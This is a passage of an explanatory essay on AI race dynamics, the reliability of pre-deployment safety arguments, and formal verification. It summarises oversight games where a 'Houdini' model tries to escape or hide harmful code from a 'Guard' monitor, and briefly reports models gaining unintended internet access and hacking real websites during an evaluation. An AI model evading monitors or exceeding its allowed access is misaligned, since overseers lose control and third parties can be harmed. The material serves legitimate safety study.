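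They also found that a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, and that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. These comparisons were not part of the original plan, so they are weaker evidence, and the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In the game, the setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game, and their choices were more extreme and less varied than people's.

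### Is it safer for rivals to know each other's progress?

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing for a dangerous military technology and found public information generally less risky than private information. States cut safety drastically when they learn they are close in the race, but compete less when they learn they are far apart.

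Neither model includes an agreement between the rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can slow down together, each prepared to race if the other does. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. The longer this delay, the harder it is to keep both firms slow. Disclosure therefore helps most when it lets rivals check an agreement, and may do harm when it only shows them how close the race is. Since companies use their best models internally first, rivals who relied on released products to check an agreement would detect cheating late.

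### Ten careful teams and one mistake

Some of the danger would remain even without the hostility. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act without the others' consent. A harmful action will happen if just one of them overestimates its value enough to take it. The most optimistic person's judgement decides the outcome, and that judgement tends to be more mistaken in larger groups.

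Suppose ten teams have each finished a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. For N teams that each err with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Shared errors reduce this figure if each team's chance of going ahead stays at 5%. If all the teams make the same mistakes, they either all go ahead or all hold back, so the chance that any team goes ahead is also 5%. If there is instead a 2.5% chance that a misunderstanding common to the whole field misleads every team, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each team's 5%, the chance that at least one team goes ahead is about 25%.

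Shared errors raised the risk with Karnofsky's 100 checkers, because one person who noticed the flaw could have saved the project. Here they lower it, because one team that misses the flaw is enough to cause the harm. Shared errors are still not reassuring, because no other team is then in a position to object. A misunderstanding common to the field could also mean that the true error rate is well above 5%. If each team had a 20% chance of error and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one team goes ahead would be 89%.

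Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to the group's decision even if they disagree. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, argues that people who allow for the chance that they are wrong suffer much less from the problem. Deferring to a group can work for a while, as when American microbiologists suspended certain genetic experiments in 1974 until they agreed on safety guidelines.

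However, a vote among AI developers would be biased towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote limited to those with the means could leave these sceptics out.

One objection to deferring to the majority is that progress often depends on people who defy it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that the right amount of caution varies between fields. The case for deferring is strongest when an action is irreversible.

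### "Better us than them"

The main argument for a careful developer to keep going assumes that if it stops, someone less careful will build powerful AI anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, sums up the reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will". A comment quoted in the discussion of *The prospect of accelerated AI safety progress* says of Anthropic that a suspension "only guarantees that some other company will be first over the edge".

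A developer that stays ahead can study dangers in the most capable models and use its lead for extra testing. It can also show rivals that safety methods work and advise governments from direct experience. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release better models has rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that a developer that can convincingly commit to caution may lead its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic used a version of the argument for staying ahead in 2026, when it revised its promises about stopping.

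Whether the argument works depends on how much safer the careful developer is and how its presence affects other developers. The figures below are invented, for a case in which a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to finish first if both take part.

| Situation | Risk if the careful developer is first | Risk if the careless developer is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
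| The careful developer leaves | – | 50% | 50% |
| It stays and the pace doesn't change | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| It stays but is only slightly safer | 45% | 50% | 47.5% |
| It stays and both developers hurry | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The careful developer has the same safety lead in the last row as in the second, but the faster race cancels the benefit.

Developers are poorly placed to judge how much safer they are than their rivals. A team that overestimates its own care is especially likely to be convinced that it should compete so that less careful teams don't get there first. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic team is the one that acts. Several rivals can also use the same argument at once. Whatever their founders' reasons, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic became three leading developers where there might have been one.

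The lead must also be large enough for the leader to do the missing safety work and stay ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a fully hostile leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the ground it would lose by doing so. With n teams, the average lead is 1/(n + 1) of the range of capability, which is a third with two teams but an eleventh with ten. Even a leader with a large lead may not use it for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause if safety knowledge is close behind capability, but it keeps racing if safety knowledge is far behind, which is when a pause would be most valuable to everyone else.

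Being first must also make a lasting difference. If a careless rival finishes six months later, its system still exists. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", since people planning harm will choose that one. The careful winner would have to stop its rivals or protect the world from them. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether winning would let anyone completely dominate the losers. If it did, the winner would hold the kind of power that made OpenAI's founders suspicious of one another.

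In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The labs are identical, so the model cannot show what a more careful one would contribute, but a third lab would have to add a great deal of safety to offset the increase of 22 percentage points. Gan also calculated what happens if one of three labs, acting on its own, slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two respond by cutting research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the prize for winning were smaller, rivals might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

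The argument is therefore weakest for a new company deciding whether to join the race. It is stronger for an established leader if its staff and chips would move to less careful rivals when it stopped. Even then, it supports staying in the race more clearly than it supports going as fast as possible.

### Nature does not grade on a curve

A developer can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe enough, just as a bridge can be better than rival designs and still collapse. Yudkowsky stopped measuring his own project against others for this reason. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Anthropic benefits from observers who judge it relative to its competitors. It argues that no team using anything like current methods could build superintelligence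 without causing a catastrophe.

The page also gives reasons to take careless rivals seriously. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people, yet both remained among the largest companies in their industries. Cutting corners can help a company compete, so a careful developer can't count on reckless ones to fail on their own. This supports one premise of the "better us than them" argument, though the page rejects its conclusion.

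How much protection the more careful developer offers depends on how hard the safety problem is. If care reduces the risk steadily, the difference between a 30% and a 50% chance of failure matters a great deal. If the careful developer would fail 95% of the time and the careless one 99%, putting the careful one in front changes almost nothing. A developer that believes the problem is that hard has good reason to want everyone to stop. According to the page, a company that feels forced to continue "should be begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race". In September 2026, some company heads did call for a general slowdown.

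According to the page, Amodei himself puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%. A developer could believe that figure and still conclude that its rivals would be worse. The public has less reason to judge the risk by that comparison. An aviation regulator would ground an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, even if every competing aircraft had a 50% chance.

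## How sure can anyone be from an argument made in advance?

A developer that cannot yet test its system can still argue that the system will be safe. Physicists had to do the same before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some had wondered whether the explosion would set fire to the air, and they had only calculations to rely on.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere as early as 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). An explosion makes the surrounding air so hot that light atomic nuclei may collide hard enough to fuse, which releases more heat. If that heat set off further fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton,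 a senior physicist on the bomb project, thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two later set out the argument in a report with Cloyd Marvin. The report compares the rate at which hot nuclei gain energy by fusing with the rate at which the electrons around them lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed that they react as often as the size of a nucleus allows. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures.

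The physicists were not all equally sure. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Hans Bethe said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible". Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to rate its risk as lower. James Conant, who watched the Trinity test, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

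Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this episode with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. He quotes the last sentence of the Konopinski report, which calls for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 similarly concludes that the model is probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but adds that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström writes that the people in charge went ahead anyway in both cases.

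Häggström gets the chronology wrong. The Konopinski report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody at the test could have ignored its closing sentence. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, in which they may have been either more or less confident. Teller's letter still gives some support to Häggström's broader point that the project's leaders were not certain.

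With the dates corrected, the comparison looks worse for AI. OpenAI published its caveat with the model, so it knew of the gap when it went ahead. It also had no calculation like the physicists', which gave a safe answer even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Later physicists could also check that calculation. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. A reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it.

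### Collisions that nature has already tried

The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a different kind of evidence. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had also worried that earlier accelerators might create "strange matter", which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or cause empty space to collapse into a lower energy state.

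*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the main reply. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and many have more energy than any accelerator can reach. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. The Moon has survived, so such collisions are probably harmless.

The reply has a gap, because a cosmic ray that hits something at rest creates products that fly off at great speed and have little chance to react with anything, while two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave a slow product behind. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 with three arguments about black holes, each needed only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay at once. If they don't decay, they probably can't shed their electric charge, and charged ones would already have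 done visible damage in nature. If they are both stable and neutral, either they grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

An older safety argument shows how a mistake can survive expert review. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. Their corrected estimate, below one in a trillion per year, still supported the original conclusion that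 the risk was very small.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Ord and his co-authors explain that such a figure is the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and the people who made the argument may be mistaken.

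An argument is either sound or flawed. These two cases cover every possibility and cannot both be true, so the total probability of disaster is the sum of its probabilities in each:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The first product, for a sound argument, is just under one in a billion. The second, for a flawed argument, is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

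The table applies the formula to other invented cases.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 10% |

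Proving disaster impossible, rather than just very unlikely, makes almost no difference, because the proof may be wrong. A second argument helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in a million cases, which cuts the total in the first row to about one in 90 million. But Knight and Leveson's programmers kept making the same mistakes as each other, which is a reason not to assume independence.

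Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts get things wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Cokol and colleagues estimated the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes. Hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

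An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model of the Castle Bravo bomb. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. The 1999 collider analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 0.01% chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%.

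These rates are only a rough guide. Most of the data come from medicine, and a rounding error seldom overturns a paper's conclusion. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. It may be tiny for black holes, because an error in the safety argument doesn't make them more dangerous. But it could be large for an AI system that can already overpower its developers, because the argument may be the main reason to expect the system to behave well.

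Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, they say, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would be enough to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

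An AI developer's safety argument can also be flawed because a safeguard it relies on is missing somewhere. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running on chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Any argument that assumed the filters covered every chat would have been flawed for those eleven months.

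### Philosophy's record

Another difficulty was that the arguments for Friendly AI depended on answers to philosophical questions. A designer who wants an AI to do good must settle, openly or by default, what "good" means, who counts as a person and how to choose under uncertainty. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post, Wei Dai argued that a powerful enough AI might make those answers permanent. The post judges the plan by the "outside view", meaning the record of similar projects rather than the details of this one. Dai observed that philosophers have made much progress but have fully solved almost no significant problem, so a small team that believed it had solved several of them correctly would probably be mistaken.

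One commenter replied that philosophy's record looks bad only because solved problems stop being called philosophy. Galileo and Newton thought of themselves as philosophers, and we now call their work physics. Dai answered that people could check proposed solutions to most of those problems by proof or experiment. That doesn't seem to be true of the questions behind Friendly AI. The commenter was right that people can't always tell in advance which questions will become checkable, but a team still needs a way to check its answers before it relies on them.

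Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page once the confusion had cleared. He also thought his methods were so unlike those of most philosophers that their failures were weak evidence about his prospects. Dai replied that a short answer can be hard to find, and gave the example of whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science whose answer is yes or no. Dai worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to find answers than that he would find wrong ones and believe they were right. The people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had missed problems that others found later. Yudkowsky's claim about his methods is little help to an outsider, who has no way to tell a better method from overconfidence.

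The strongest reply, apparently from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, was that a developer may not have to solve these problems. People could build an AI that leaves them in control and able to go on thinking, or one that pursues what they would want if they thought for longer. They wouldn't need a formal definition of control to stay in control. Whether such an AI follows their wishes is mainly a question of fact, though it is hard to test.

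Dai raised two objections. First, an advanced AI will inevitably influence which options people have and what they choose, so it is unclear what "remaining in control" means. Second, developers who take time to keep control may fall behind those who don't.

Christiano's reply still answers the claim that every safe design needs final answers in philosophy, because a developer can try to keep its mistakes correctable instead of avoiding them all. Dai's point about checking still holds too, but it now applies to control. Before the system exists, nobody can observe whether people will be able to correct it. Christiano's reply did not make him confident about the outcome. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. That month he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it",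 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### The Compton constant

Experiments may at least help people judge whether they can keep control of powerful AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the probability that superintelligence escapes human control, which they call the "Compton constant". Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, has urged developers to calculate it before they build such a system.

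The name refers to a story that Compton supported the Trinity test after his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. In other versions, the figure is 3 in a million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, so it is weak evidence that anyone calculated such a figure in 1945.

Their method begins with games between two AI models. A "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. In one game the Houdini hides a harmful function in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company. Each model receives an Elo rating, as chess players do, so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

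P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

If the two sides have equal ratings, each wins half the time. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues plot how models' ratings in a game vary with their general ability, and use this to estimate how well supervision would work as both sides improve.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" considers a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so two steps that each work 90% of the time give a chain that works 81% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the best chain succeeded in 9.4% of cases in the escape game, 10.0% in the hidden-code game and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a liar. It succeeded in 51.7% of cases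 in a debate game, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in that game.

These results imply failure rates of 48 to 91%, but Engels and colleagues do not present them as estimates of the Compton constant. The games were simple, and the models were following instructions to deceive rather than pursuing aims of their own. The escapes were also only simulated. Still, the figures show how quickly supervision could weaken if real systems behaved like the models in these games.

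Keeping the risk from each system small and constant would not be enough if developers kept building new ones. If each new system had a 10% chance of escaping permanently, the chance that developers were still in control would fall below half after the seventh.

### Words in place of numbers

No developer appears to have published a calculated Compton constant. Anthropic has come closest by publishing assessments of the danger from its existing models, but it states the results in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had put the Singularity Institute's chance of failure above 90% in 2012, was one of those colleagues. Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

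By August 2026, Anthropic had a more formal argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company's report divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the report multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. The paper also shows that Anthropic describes most of these terms with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied.

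Many of the terms also depend on one claim, that the models are not good at hiding what they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three factors is 10%, which gives a risk of one in 1,000. If there is a 2% chance that the claim is false, in which case each factor would be 50%, the total risk rises to about one in 290. Anthropic makes a rough correction of this sort. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's conclusion that its argument supports a rating of "very low" but that it chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty". This follows the flawed-argument formula without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how large an allowance Anthropic made.

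People inside and outside the companies do give numbers, but these are about future systems, which is a different question. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other estimates, from Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who has said 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "just making a wild guess".

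Expert estimates vary this widely because AI has no theory from which to compute the answer. In the 1940s, physicists knew which quantities would determine whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use an upper limit based on the known size of a nucleus. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how far a trained system's aims can differ from the intended ones. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for the safety of particle colliders, because nature has produced no earlier superintelligences to study.

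Some researchers are trying to build such a theory. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI capability and people's ability to oversee it. In one of its examples, the share of work devoted to capability shrinks towards zero as AI improves, which prevents a runaway explosion, but oversight still fails to keep up. The result depends on how quickly oversight research becomes harder, which nobody has measured. The paper calls its measure of adequate oversight "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment".

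Without a theory, developers can still test parts of their arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an argument about a rare catastrophe also correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. Anthropic's case depends partly on detecting model misbehavior through monitoring. According to thezvi, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

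## Can a design be guaranteed safe, or guaranteed to shut down, before it is built?

A sound mathematical proof holds in every case its assumptions cover, including cases nobody has tested. The Singularity Institute hoped to have a proof of safety before it switched on a superhuman AI, and some researchers still want one for powerful AI. Others have looked for a design that would at least shut itself down if its builders had made a mistake.

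### What a proof about a program shows

Suppose a hospital pump contains a short program that limits the dose of a drug. The program reads the requested dose, x. If x is more than 100 units, it returns 100, and otherwise it returns x. The engineers' specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, is that the output never exceeds 100. To prove that the program meets it, they consider two cases. If x is above 100, the output is exactly 100. If x is 100 or less, the output is x, which is at most 100. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs, more than testers could ever try.

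The pump may still be dangerous even though the proof contains no error. If a nurse types −500 by mistake, the program returns −500, which satisfies the specification, and nobody knows what the motor will do. A dose of 100 may kill a child. A worn valve may let through twice the dose that the program requests. The first two dangers come from the specification, and the third comes from an unstated assumption about the valve.

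Computer scientists call this method formal verification, and it has worked well on some real systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a US military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the program. Programmers can also write ordinary software in a way that makes it easier to prove correct, but they don't write a trained neural network line by line.

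### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend such guarantees to AI. The approach requires three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification or, failing that, puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

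Each part can be weak or strong. The table gives some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish.

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | None needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a limited property | A complete statement of everything people might want |
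| Verifier | No measurable guarantee | Automated attempts to make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, while a developer of superintelligence may not survive the first failure.

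The specification is hard to write for an AI that does many kinds of work. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. For example, a capable system might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining.

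Errors in the world model add up over time. Suppose the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. An AI that provably meets its specification according to the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves it again.

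An outsider could examine all three parts before the developer trains anything, because the method does not depend on how the AI works. In one version, the AI remains a black box and the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. The assurance available in advance is then a rule that no unproved output may be used. That rule protects people only if the developer applies it to every output, and a rival that skips the check may be able to offer a faster product.

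### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that such models are possible for the dangers that matter most. A proof applies exact rules to symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to deduce what will happen to a person or a city. Even with those rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of everything the AI might affect. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles in time to help.

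Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They say that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that people must learn by observation. Two of their examples differ in how much they depend on such facts. They think engineers could build a DNA-making machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is plausible if the machine only has to compare each order with a list. They also imagine an AI that limits the risk from any DNA sequence, including new ones, and that requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

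They have three replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. An AI that can reliably carry out a complicated plan to take over must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

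The last reply is a good reason to write a model down, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate. The argument about takeover plans shows at most that an AI could contain a good enough model, and people would still have to be able to read and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting people, but the longer the list, the fewer useful actions will meet that requirement. For example, an AI couldn't recommend a drug if it had to guarantee that the patient would be safe however they used it.

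Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from superintelligence, but they do not ask for a proof that it is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. Its example is an attack called rowhammer. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can change a protected memory cell. But a program that rapidly changes the cells on either side can disturb the protected one electrically, because real transistors don't behave like those in the diagram. Dalrymple and colleagues know of such attacks and propose building hardware from simple verified parts that reveal any tampering, but this approach would also depend on a correct model of those parts.

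Yudkowsky and Soares say they approve of justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with a slightly faulty seat belt, so a developer can't answer them by pointing out that nobody can ever be certain.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann says this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

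The programme has since given up much of that plan. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it stopped developing specialised AI models to use its tools, because general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

*Safeguarded AI* also announces that ARIA has cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. The agency had hoped that a gatekeeper would greatly reduce risk compared with open access to a general chatbot. It concluded that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally dangerous AI without it.

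By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "less likely". The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would make society harder to attack with AI, but it would not show whether the next AI system is safe to build.

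### The comparison with cryptography

In a debate with Shulman about the ability of Friendly AI teams, Wei Dai used an example from cryptography. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure, and someone later breaks it. Either the proof contains a mistake, or the proof is correct but its formal definition of "secure" leaves out something an attacker can do. Cryptographers were still making both kinds of mistake after decades of work on how to write such proofs. Dai expected that proving an AI is friendly would be even harder, and that researchers would not have decades to practice.

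Another participant asked why friendliness should resemble cryptography, since proofs that an ordinary algorithm works seem to fail less often. Dai gave two reasons for the difference. People can test an algorithm, which exposes most false claims before anyone tries to prove them. It is also easier to define correctness for an algorithm than security for a code. A sorting program, for example, is correct if it puts every list in order. Dai thought friendliness would be harder than security both to test and to define.

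Karnofsky quoted this comparison when he estimated the chance of failure at more than 90%, and he thought the comparison understated the danger. A verifier checks a design only against the specification, so it would not catch the catastrophic intentions on his list. His worry about the AI's model of the world also applies to the models that people supply, since Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

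One commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* objected that nobody had proposed skipping testing, which would be "a very silly thing to do". Testing would catch some errors, but the proof matters most when the system first becomes able to overpower its developers, and a test of a weaker version can't reproduce that situation.

### HAWK

HAWK, a cryptographic method for making digital signatures, has since provided a clear example of a proof that did not guarantee what it seemed to. Web browsers use digital signatures to confirm that a site is genuine. HAWK's designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard.

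HAWK relies on a puzzle about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a tidy description of a lattice, and the public key is a scrambled description of the same one. Scrambling is easy, but cryptographers believed that recovering a tidy description was extremely hard. HAWK came with a proof that anyone who could forge its signatures could also solve a lattice puzzle of this kind. Saarinen (2026) observes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while their assumptions became less clean. In May 2026, NIST asked for more analysis of the puzzle as HAWK used it.

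Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together, and one had dismissed the key idea as unworkable before another made it work.

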